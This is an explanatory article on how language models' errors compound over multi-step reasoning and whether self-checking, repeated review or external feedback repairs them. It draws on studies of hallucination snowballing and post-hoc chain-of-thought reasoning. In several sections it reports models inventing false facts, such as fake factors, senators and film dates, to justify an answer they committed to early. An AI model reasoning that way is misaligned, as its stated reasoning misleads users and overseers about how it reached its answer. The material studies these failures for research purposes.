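# Whether language models detect and recover from their own errors in multi-step reasoning

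## How errors build up in a chain of steps, and what a correcting step must do

People use large language models for tasks that take many steps, such as writing a proof, doing a long calculation or changing a large piece of software, and the models usually make an error somewhere in tasks this long. An error that the model catches delays the work only a little, but every later step may depend on an error it misses. Similarly, in systems where one model call passes its result to another, the receiving call can correct a faulty result, pass it on, or introduce an error into a correct one.

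### Tokens, steps and calls

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the process in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token from that distribution, and the token joins the input for the next prediction. This is called autoregressive generation. The function that turns input into probabilities stays the same at every step. The 2023 forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* explains that no separate "mind state" carries concepts from one token to the next, so whatever the model has worked out so far is in the text.

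A mistake therefore stays in the input, or context, unless something removes or overrides it. In the post's chess example, a model writes that a queen "was captured" when it is still on the board, later text treats the capture as fact, and soon the moves make no sense. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the field's older name for this, exposure bias. Once an error occurs, the model has to continue a text that already differs from the correct one.

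Most experiments on the subject count steps rather than tokens. A step is one unit of reasoning or action that someone can judge right or wrong by itself: a line of a proof, an addition, a command typed into a computer. Two ways of scoring a run of steps can give very different results. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define step accuracy as the share of steps that correctly update the previous result, even if that result was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given step. If a model correctly adds 5 to a running total that is already wrong, the step counts as correct but the run still counts as failed.

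Developers can also spread the work over several calls. A subcall is a separate call to a model that solves or checks one part of a larger task, and it normally receives only the text that the calling program passes to it. In a chain, each call works on the result of the previous call. In a tree, a call splits the problem into parts, separate calls solve the parts, and further calls combine the results. If a job has 64 parts and the system combines results two at a time, it needs 64 calls to solve the parts and 63 to combine them, or 127 in total. In a chain of 127 calls, an error in the first call passes through 126 others before it reaches the end, while an error in solving one part of the tree passes through only six. The tree has as many places where something can go wrong, but an error in one branch cannot mislead a call working on another branch, because that call's context does not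 include the text containing the error. The disadvantage is that only six later calls could catch the error.

Correcting an error takes detection, localization and repair. Suppose a model is working out a budget and writes in line three that 17 × 24 is 398, when it is 408. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, perhaps only that the total looks low. Localization means identifying line three as the source. Repair means writing 408 there and redoing the lines that used 398. A model may be able to do one of these and not another. It can also raise a false alarm by marking a correct line as wrong.

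Methods of correction also differ in where the information about the error comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its output without any new information. External feedback comes from outside the model, for example from a failed software test, a source document, a proof checker or a person. Some experiments use oracle feedback, in which the experimenters tell the model whether its answer matches the known correct one. This is useful for measuring how well a model repairs errors, but it is unrealistic in practice, because someone who already had the correct answer would not need the model.

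### When nothing gets repaired

The simplest account of how errors build up gives every step the same probability p of being right, regardless of what came before, and allows no repairs, so that one error ruins the task. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. To find how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms:

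t = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call this length the horizon. If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, it finishes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.366. Its 50% horizon is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. For a 90% chance of success, the task can be at most ten steps long.

For small error rates, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% extends the horizon from about 69 steps to about 693. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a commenter who found it discouraging that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of a coherent text. Sinha and colleagues instead emphasize that an improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, which looks negligible on a short test, doubles the length of task the model can complete.

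LeCun's argument about compounding errors is the best-known version of the discouraging reading. His slides for a March 2023 debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, included one headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a talk at MIT that July, LeCun (2023) defined e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^t with p = 1 − e and t = n. He concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, he was still making the argument in September 2025.

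The algebra is undisputed, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, disputes that it describes the systems people actually run. Whether it does depends on the formula's two assumptions, that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that the model cannot recover from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. Experiments on self-correction in effect test these assumptions.

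The assumption of a constant error rate looks doubtful, and the formula may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that it is too pessimistic because tokens differ in their risk of error. Grammar and the preceding text nearly determine most tokens, and in one measurement they cite, only about 9% depended much on distant context. If 9 of every 100 tokens carry a 1% risk of error and the rest almost none, the chance of getting all 100 right is 91%, compared with 37% if every token carries a 1% risk. Their argument combines other researchers' findings, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the two error rates and the number of key tokens together on one benchmark, so it gives a reason to doubt the formula but hardly a replacement for it. The formula can also be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues found that step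 accuracy fell as a task went on, partly because the model's own earlier errors were in its context. In the rough mathematical model in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), an effect of this kind makes the failure rate itself grow geometrically.

The bluntest objection was to the assumption that a model cannot recover from an error. A commenter under the forum post replied that a model reasoning in writing can review a wrong answer and correct it, so the probability of error rises and then falls, which (1 − e)^n does not allow. LeCun's defender in the thread answered that a model trained purely to imitate finished human text sees few examples of its own kind of mistake followed by the right correction, and that a collection of examples covering all the ways of going wrong would have to be bigger than the internet. The disagreement is therefore about whether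 training can teach recovery. That was hard to settle by argument in 2023, and later reasoning models are a different test case from the models in that thread because they learn by reinforcement to write out long working before they answer. The formula is still a useful baseline for a system that corrects none of its errors.

### A check after every step

Now let something inspect each step before the next one begins. It could be the same model, another model or a program. Let e be the probability that a step is wrong, r the fraction of wrong steps that the check puts right, and h the fraction of correct steps that it damages. A step can end up wrong in two ways: it was wrong and stayed wrong, or it was right and the check spoiled it. Adding these up gives

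new error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)h

When errors are rare, a check that repairs most of them can still raise the error rate. Suppose e = 0.01 and a check repairs 90% of errors but damages 1% of correct steps. The remaining errors come to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the new ones come to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The total is 0.0109, which is worse than the 0.01 without any check, because the check has 99 times as many chances to damage a correct step as to repair a wrong one.

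The break-even point follows from setting the new error equal to e. The terms reduce to er = (1 − e)h, so the check helps only if

h < er / (1 − e)

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, this limit is 0.0091, or about one correct step in 110. The limit falls as the solver makes fewer errors. If the solver is wrong one time in ten, the same check can damage up to 10% of correct steps and still break even, but if the solver is wrong one time in a thousand, the check must damage fewer than one correct step in a thousand.

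The difference in h becomes very large over a long chain. The values in the table come from the p^t formula with the new error rate, again using e = 0.01 and r = 0.9.

| Damage rate h | Error per step | Success after 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| no check | 0.0100 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.0109 | 33% | 63 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 82% | 348 steps |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 90% | 693 steps |

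*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) breaks r and h into parts that match the abilities described above. The repaired fraction, r, is the chance that the check flags an error times the chance that a flagged error gets fixed. The damage rate, h, is the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the resulting "correction" breaks a correct step. A check that flags 95% of errors and fixes 95% of those repairs about 90% of all errors. If it also flags 5% of correct steps and ruins 20% of those, its damage rate is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which makes it the losing check from the example.

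False alarms do less harm when the response to them is milder. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes a system that discards each rejected step, rather than editing it, and tries again until the check accepts one. The odds that an accepted step is wrong equal the original odds, e / (1 − e), multiplied by the rate at which the check accepts wrong steps and divided by the rate at which it accepts right ones. Any check that accepts right steps more often than wrong ones therefore lowers the odds of error. If the check has error rates like those of the losing check, accepting 10% of wrong steps and rejecting 1% of right ones, the error rate among accepted steps falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. Even if it rejected half of all right steps, the error rate would be only about 0.002, and each step would take about two attempts. A false alarm here wastes an attempt but rarely leads to a wrong step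 replacing a right one, because a new attempt is right 99% of the time.

This result depends on the attempts being independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time it tries a step, a retry mostly repeats the mistake and gives the check another chance to miss it. In some tasks, a retry also cannot fix a false alarm, because the check's verdict is the final answer. For example, a model checking a correct 60-line proof gives the wrong answer if it objects to a single line. False alarms compound over the lines of a proof, as errors do over a chain of steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) computes that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per line gives a correct proof of that length a 94% chance of passing. By the same calculation, a 1% rate would lower that chance to 55%.

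### Going over the same answer repeatedly

People also ask a model to look over a complete answer, and then to look over the revised answer, and so on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe this with two probabilities. Call con the chance that a right answer stays right through a round of review, and cri the chance that the review puts a wrong answer right. In the terms used for a single check, con is 1 − h and cri is r. If the share of right answers before a round is a, then after it the share is

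a × con + (1 − a) × cri

Accuracy stops moving when this expression equals a. Solving for a gives the limit

cri / (1 − con + cri)

and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by con − cri. The starting accuracy does not appear in the limit at all.

If con = 0.95 and cri = 0.20, the limit is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the gap between the solver's accuracy and that limit. A solver that starts at 50% rises to 57.5% after one round and about 73% after five. A solver that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round and about 82% after five. The review has the same chance of fixing a wrong answer and of spoiling a right one in both cases, but it helps the first solver and harms the second because they start with different proportions of right answers. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which is true only for a solver that starts below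 it.

They tested the mathematical model over five rounds of review with eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B-Instruct, on eight datasets. They estimated con and cri from a single round and predicted the rest of the curve, and the measured accuracy closely matched the prediction. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to values from 0% to 100%, the results converged on the same figure every time. When the review prompt was "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell towards its limit. The question made the model more likely to abandon right answers, which lowers con.

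With oracle feedback, a right answer is never revised, so con is 1, the limit is 100%, and every round corrects another share of the wrong answers. With cri still at 0.20, the solver that starts at 50% would reach about 84% after five rounds and 95% after ten. Yang and colleagues take this as an argument for external feedback, which approximates an oracle, and they say their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". That last claim is stronger than the theory supports. The theory shows that review has a ceiling for given values of con and cri, but it doesn't predict those values for a model with different training, and all the models they tested are older than the current reasoning models. They also name multi-step reasoning and external feedback as settings that still need testing.

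Another weakness is the assumption that con and cri stay constant from round to round. Because some questions are harder than others, the answers still wrong after several rounds will tend to be those the model cannot fix, so cri should drift down. In the measurements on Llama3-8B-Instruct, both rates stayed nearly constant, which supports the assumption for that model over a handful of rounds. Other groups have also modeled revision with this pair of rates. *MarkovScale* (2026) treats repeated revision as a chain with two states, correct and wrong, and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) extends the idea from self-review to sequences of different operations.

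For strong models, initial accuracy matters more than any other term in the formula. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that when a model already answers most questions correctly, a review has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix. If a model is right 95% of the time, a review that spoils 2% of its right answers and fixes 38% of its wrong ones leaves its accuracy unchanged. Such a model can therefore show little net gain from self-review even if it is quite good at repairing errors.

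### What makes a call an error-correcting link

A subcall is an error-correcting link if its output is wrong less often than the input it received. With e now standing for the error rate of the input, the break-even condition er > (1 − e)h rearranges to

e > h / (h + r)

The right-hand side is an error floor set by the call itself, equal to one minus the limit of repeated review. For the check with r = 0.9 and h = 0.01, the floor is 1.1%. That check improves inputs with an error rate above 1.1% and worsens those with a lower one, which is why it failed on steps with an error rate of 1%. A series of identical checks can bring the error rate down towards 1.1% but no lower, and only if each check catches the same share of the errors left by the one before. Copies of one model may well overlook the same errors.

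In a chain where every call also does new work, recovery keeps the probability of a sound state from falling toward zero. Suppose each step turns a sound state into a faulty one with probability 0.01, as before, and restores a faulty state with probability 0.20. Miranda proposes fitting this two-state model to data as an alternative to LeCun's formula. The algebra is the same as for repeated review, so the probability of being in a sound state levels off at 0.20 / 0.21, about 95%, however long the chain. Without recovery, it would be 37% after 100 steps and practically zero after 1,000. To restore a sound state, a later step has to undo everything the error has affected since it occurred, which gets harder the longer the error goes unnoticed.

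A call that combines branches of a tree must correct more errors than a step in a chain, because it receives the errors of every branch. If it receives two results that are each wrong 1% of the time, at least one is wrong in about 2% of cases. To keep the error rate of its own result at 1%, the call must correct half of the faulty pairs and introduce no errors into the others.

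## Defending a first wrong answer about primes, senators and flights

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is actually 9685). When they asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. They called this hallucination snowballing, where a "hallucination" is a plausible false statement. A model that has made one false claim makes others to stay consistent with it, although it can recognize them as false when asked about them separately. If that is right, the model can detect the error but does not do so while writing.

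### Why the first token matters

Zhang and colleagues predicted snowballing when the model states its answer before any reasoning and answering the question correctly takes more computation than the model can do while producing a single token.

People usually start their answers to yes-or-no questions with "yes" or "no", and models that learn from human text do the same. In the experiment, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's answers and 98.4% of ChatGPT's. Once "No" is in the context, a coherent continuation has to explain why 9677 is not prime, and any such explanation is false because 9677 is prime.

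The other condition rests on a result in complexity theory. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. Finding a route through a list of flights involves a chain of such calculations, because where the third flight can start depends on where the second one landed. Unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false, a transformer cannot solve route-finding or primality testing in general while producing a single token. It can solve them over many tokens by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

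Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only above a certain problem size. It doesn't show that a list of 12 flights or a number like 9677 is large enough. There are only 2,262 primes below 20,000, so a network could in principle memorize them all. The theory gives a reason to expect errors on such questions, but the experiment had to show that they occur.

### The experiment

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the answer was always yes. The second asked whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a particular college, and the answer was always no. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The flights formed two unconnected networks, with the starting city in one and the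 destination in the other, so the answer was always no.

Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a wrong answer needed a specific claim to support it: a factorization, a named senator or a flight that was not on the list. The researchers extracted that claim and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the original answer in the context. For example, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in the new session it gave his college as Bowdoin.

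ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 16.6%. Every wrong answer came with a justification, and in the separate check ChatGPT recognized 67% of the false claims and GPT-4 87%. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), a longer version for the machine learning conference ICML, also includes Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat and a rerun of the OpenAI models. The table shows the share of questions each model got wrong and the share of those wrong answers for which it later recognized its supporting claim as false.

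| Model | Flights: wrong / recognized | Primes: wrong / recognized | Senators: wrong / recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 82% / 97% | 68% / 37% | 31% / 64% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 88% / 94% | 75% / 93% | 87% / 74% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 97% / 97% | 50% / 87% | 53% / 97% |
| ChatGPT, March 2024 | 97% / 96% | 95% / 99% | 74% / 98% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% / 93% | 99% / 97% | 53% / 90% |

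These percentages follow from the published counts. For ChatGPT on senators, the paper reports recognition rates of 69% and 77%, which do not match its counts of wrong answers.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In 2023, ChatGPT recognized nearly all of its invented flights, which it could check against the prompt, but only 37% of its false factors, which it had to test by division. The other 63% were ordinary errors by the paper's definition, because ChatGPT got them wrong in both sessions.

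### What a single correct answer does to the numbers

A program that always answered "no" would score 0% on the primes and 100% on the senators and flights. Accuracy on these sets therefore depends both on what a model can work out and on which answer it favors when unsure. GPT-4 wrongly answered "no" on the primes and "yes" on the senators and flights, so its errors were not due to a preference for one word. It may still have favored a different answer for each kind of question.

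Leaning towards "no" is sensible for primes, because only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, and about 28% of those that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A model that cannot test 9677 in one step and guesses from frequency will call it composite. This fits the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) that models guess because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". On a mixed set of primes and composites, the same guess would often have been right. GPT-4's 16.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would go wrong on everyday questions, and weak evidence that it was worse than ChatGPT.

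The separate checks have a similar weakness. They included only false claims, so the right answer was always "no", as it is for "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" A model that rejected everything would have recognized 100% of its errors. The experiment measured detection but not false alarms, so it doesn't show whether such a check would improve a chain of steps. ChatGPT did not reject everything in 2023, since it rejected only 37% of its false factors. GPT-4's results on primes in March 2024 are harder to interpret. It called 494 of the 500 primes composite and then rejected 97% of its own factors, which could reflect correct division or a habit of answering "no" to questions about large numbers.

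### The attempted remedies

Asking for the reasoning first worked best. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut ChatGPT's average error rate from 60.1% to 9.4% and GPT-4's from 83.4% to 3.9%, and both models got every senator question right. A model that writes out its reasoning can try dividing 9677 by the 25 primes below 100 before it answers. The result is also the paper's best evidence that the order of reasoning and answer matters, since the model and the question stayed the same and most of the false claims disappeared.

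Of the remaining errors, 55 of GPT-4's 58 and 123 of ChatGPT's 141 still involved claims that the model could recognize as false. Although these shares are high, the number of snowballed answers had fallen from 1,086 to 55 for GPT-4 and from 619 to 123 for ChatGPT. The remaining cases show that a snowball can start in the middle of the reasoning. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when there were two, and then made up a third, to city C, which it rejected in a separate session.

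The 2024 version reports limits to this remedy. LLaMA-2-70B-chat did no better on average with the added sentence. Zhang and colleagues also combined three problems into one question, such as whether any of three numbers was not prime. GPT-4 got 70% of these prime questions wrong even when told to think step by step. If it had erred independently on each number at its earlier rate of 7.4%, it would have got about 21% wrong. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers before working them out. The question set may contain errors, however, because 2171, one of the numbers in the printed example, is not prime (it is 13 × 167).

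Changing how the software picks tokens did little to reduce errors. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, so it might sometimes replace a wrong "No" with "Yes", but GPT-4 still got 81.7% of the questions wrong at 0.9, the highest temperature tested. Beam search extends several candidate texts and chooses the most probable one overall. With ten candidates, LLaMA-2-70B-chat made fewer errors on primes and more on senators, and its average error rate did not change. The researchers also suggested training models on wrong solutions followed by a retraction, but they could not fine-tune the OpenAI models to try it.

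### Did the model know while it was writing?

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could reject 13 as a factor when asked about it directly, but not that it had already identified 13 as wrong when it wrote "13 × 745". Kalai and colleagues explain how a model can write something it would reject if asked. Generating a valid statement is harder than judging one, because it in effect requires judging every candidate. They prove that a model with only its initial training on text generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting valid statements from invalid ones. The question about 13 lets the network use its computation for one division, whereas writing a factorization requires it to choose among many numbers, none of which is correct after "No, 9677 is not prime".

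Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested the inference more directly. They asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and kept the wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked separate questions. When allowed to continue writing after these answers, the models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of them, depending on the model and question set. Yang and Jia also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, on unrelated true and false answers. By this measure, the models often "believed" their wrong answers when they gave them. Shifting the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, right or wrong, while shifting them towards "correct" nearly eliminated retraction.

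So these models could recognize a wrong answer when asked about it later, but mostly did not use that knowledge while writing. The result comes from small models recalling facts, and a probe is an imperfect measure of belief. Still, it is evidence against the idea that models knowingly defend false claims. It is compatible with the definition of snowballing, which requires only that the model can separately recognize the claim as false.

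Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that an early commitment to an answer can cause false claims, and that a model can commit before it writes its first word. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-choice question. On most of these, a probe could predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began. The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the wrong answer, the models often switched to it and invented premises to match, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The push continued through the whole response, so it was stronger than a single early mistake. Pushing the activations rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model they also tested.

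### Newer models on similar questions

Reasoning models mostly avoid defending a wrong first answer because they no longer begin with the answer. In a small example from Kalai and colleagues, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked for just the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose training had in effect built in the instruction to think step by step, went through the letters one by one and found the single D.

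The closest test on a range of newer models also fixes the problem of the single correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river lies south of a given place and whether that place lies south of the river. Exactly one question in each pair has the answer yes. They asked 15 models to reason before answering and looked for pairs where a model consistently gave both questions the same answer, matching its general tendency to say yes or no to that type of question. The model often changed the facts to support its answers, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

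GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on two pairs, or 0.04%. When the researchers raised Claude's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the rate rose slightly, because the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had previously declined to answer. These figures cover only systematic contradictions, not all false claims, so they can't be compared directly with the 87% for GPT-4. They do suggest that defending a biased answer had become rare in the better reasoning models by 2025.

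Reasoning models can still invent facts about a problem, but these may cause a wrong answer rather than defend one. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, asked six reasoning models whether the points of a graph could be colored so that no two connected points shared a color. The models sometimes added connections that were not in the prompt, much as GPT-4 had added flights, and these seem to have led to wrong answers. In one version of the task, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared a graph uncolorable 39 times, and 33 of those answers would have been correct if the connections it invented had existed. The researchers also saw models notice an invented connection and correct themselves before answering, but did not count how often.

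The same problem occurs when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that models that write from left to right lose much accuracy when asked to answer first, whereas diffusion models, which can fill in the uncertain parts of a text last, do not. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a conclusion-first format canceled the benefit of a structured reasoning prompt in tests on a trick question about getting to a car wash. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model that gave an answer that conflicted with the question's premise in 85–100% of runs, even with 4,096 tokens for thinking.

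### Long factual answers

Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing, in which one mistake leads to more, also occurs in open-ended writing. The evidence is mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and found that the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word texts to about 90.5% in 500-word ones. To test whether early errors were responsible, they altered the first sentence, for example by giving Harrison Ford the wrong birth date, and let the model continue. The second sentence became 0.5 percentage points less accurate, but the text after the first sentence was as accurate overall as before. They concluded that longer texts are less accurate mainly because the model runs out of facts it can reliably recall.

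A wrong birth date is a mild test, however, because almost nothing else in an actor's biography has to change to fit it, whereas justifying "9677 is not prime" requires a false factor. The experiment shows that errors don't spread automatically, but it is weaker evidence about claims that later sentences have to support.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that errors cluster in long answers from open models with thinking switched off. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make a false claim after a false one as after a true one, and this ratio rose to 1.71 for the model with 8 billion parameters. Over the same range, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%, and larger models generally made fewer false claims overall. The paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading if taken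 to mean that they make more false claims.

Zhao and colleagues also found clustering, but called the correlation of about 0.1 between neighboring facts weak. But for a model that gets about 8% of its facts wrong, that correlation implies an error rate of roughly 17% after a false fact and 7% after a true one, a larger ratio than Chakrabarti's. The correlation faded after one fact. Clustering alone can't show that one error causes the next, because neighboring claims are often about the same obscure matter. Chakrabarti therefore intervened between claims, using a stronger model to steer the choice of tokens, and prevented 21–60% of the false claims that would otherwise have followed another false claim. This suggests a causal link, but some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

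Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in conversations. In *HalluHard*, they put 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding to models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and another model asked the follow-up questions. False or unsupported claims became more frequent in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to errors carried forward. The follow-up questions may also have grown more specialized, which would raise the error rate even if no errors carried forward. Thinking lowered the rate, although more thinking did not always lower it further. About 30% of the claims from the best configuration, Opus 4.5 with web search, were still false or unsupported.

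## Asking a model to review its own answer

If a model can reject a false claim when asked about it separately, asking it to check its own answer looks like an easy way to remove errors. In 2023, three groups reported that this worked. Kim and colleagues' method, RCI, had a model criticize and improve its answers, which raised scores by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion had a model write about what went wrong in a failed attempt before trying again. Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine alternated between feedback and revision. Self-Refine's original results, reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), were uneven. GPT-4's score rose from 3.8 to 36.2 on rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 on mathematics.

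In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, criticizes its answer in response to an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answers again with its first answer and its criticism in the context. One round takes three calls, and two rounds take five.

In one example, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absences twice and answered $18. When told to review its answer, it corrected the total to $24. In another example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that two yogurts a day for 30 days cost $75 when four yogurts cost $5. Given the same instruction to review its answer, it wrongly reported a mistake in the calculation.

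### With and without the right answer

Both examples come from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers suspected that the reported gains came from oracle feedback, so they ran the procedure with and without it. With oracle feedback, they compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped as soon as it matched. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

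| Model and test | First answer | With oracle feedback | Review, round 1 | Review, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

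Some of these differences are small. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 200 questions per set, or 100 for HotpotQA, so its drop from 95.5% to 91.5% is a net loss of eight questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is much larger, a net loss of about 460 questions out of 1,221.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They attribute the sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA to wrong options that often look relevant to the question, so an instruction to find problems can easily push the model towards one of them.

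The oracle results don't show much skill at repair either. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing among the options not yet rejected would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so its reasoning added little to the elimination. Guessing doesn't work on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, and GPT-3.5 fixed about a third of its errors there. Some of those fixes may have come simply from trying again.

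### Three faults in the earlier experiments

RCI and Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment used the known answer to decide when to stop reviewing, so a review could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The criticism does not apply to Reflexion's games and programming experiments, where the feedback came from the game or from running the code and would also be available to a real user.

Other studies compared methods that used different numbers of responses. Du and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which three copies of ChatGPT answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues repeated this on the whole GSM8K test set and compared it with majority voting, in which the model answers several times independently and the most common answer wins. Debate scored 83.2% after one round, which takes six responses, while voting among six answers scored 85.3%.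 After a second round, which brings the total to nine responses, debate scored 83.0%, while voting among nine answers scored 88.2%. A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate improved accuracy, but by less than voting with the same number of responses.

Self-Refine used a weak first prompt in one of its tasks, which was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of the words, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. With these prompts, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after review. Huang and colleagues told the model in the first prompt to include "*ALL*" of the words, and coverage rose to 81.8% with a single call. When they then applied Self-Refine's review, coverage fell to 75.1%.

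Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned these criticisms into conditions for a fair test. The experiment must not use the known answer, and the review must start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information. If a method searches the web only during the review, the improvement may come from the search itself, which the model could have done before it answered. Feedback from running a program is fairer, since there is nothing to run until the model has written some code. A claim that self-correction beats other methods also needs a comparison with a strong alternative, such as voting, that uses a similar amount of computation.

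By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to May 2024 in which a model improved its answers to general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Models could usually revise well when the feedback was reliable, so the main difficulty was producing reliable feedback. Kamoi and colleagues also set conditions for negative results, such as trying strong review prompts, and noted that most studies of self-review, including Huang and colleagues', used simple ones.

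### Later tests with more models

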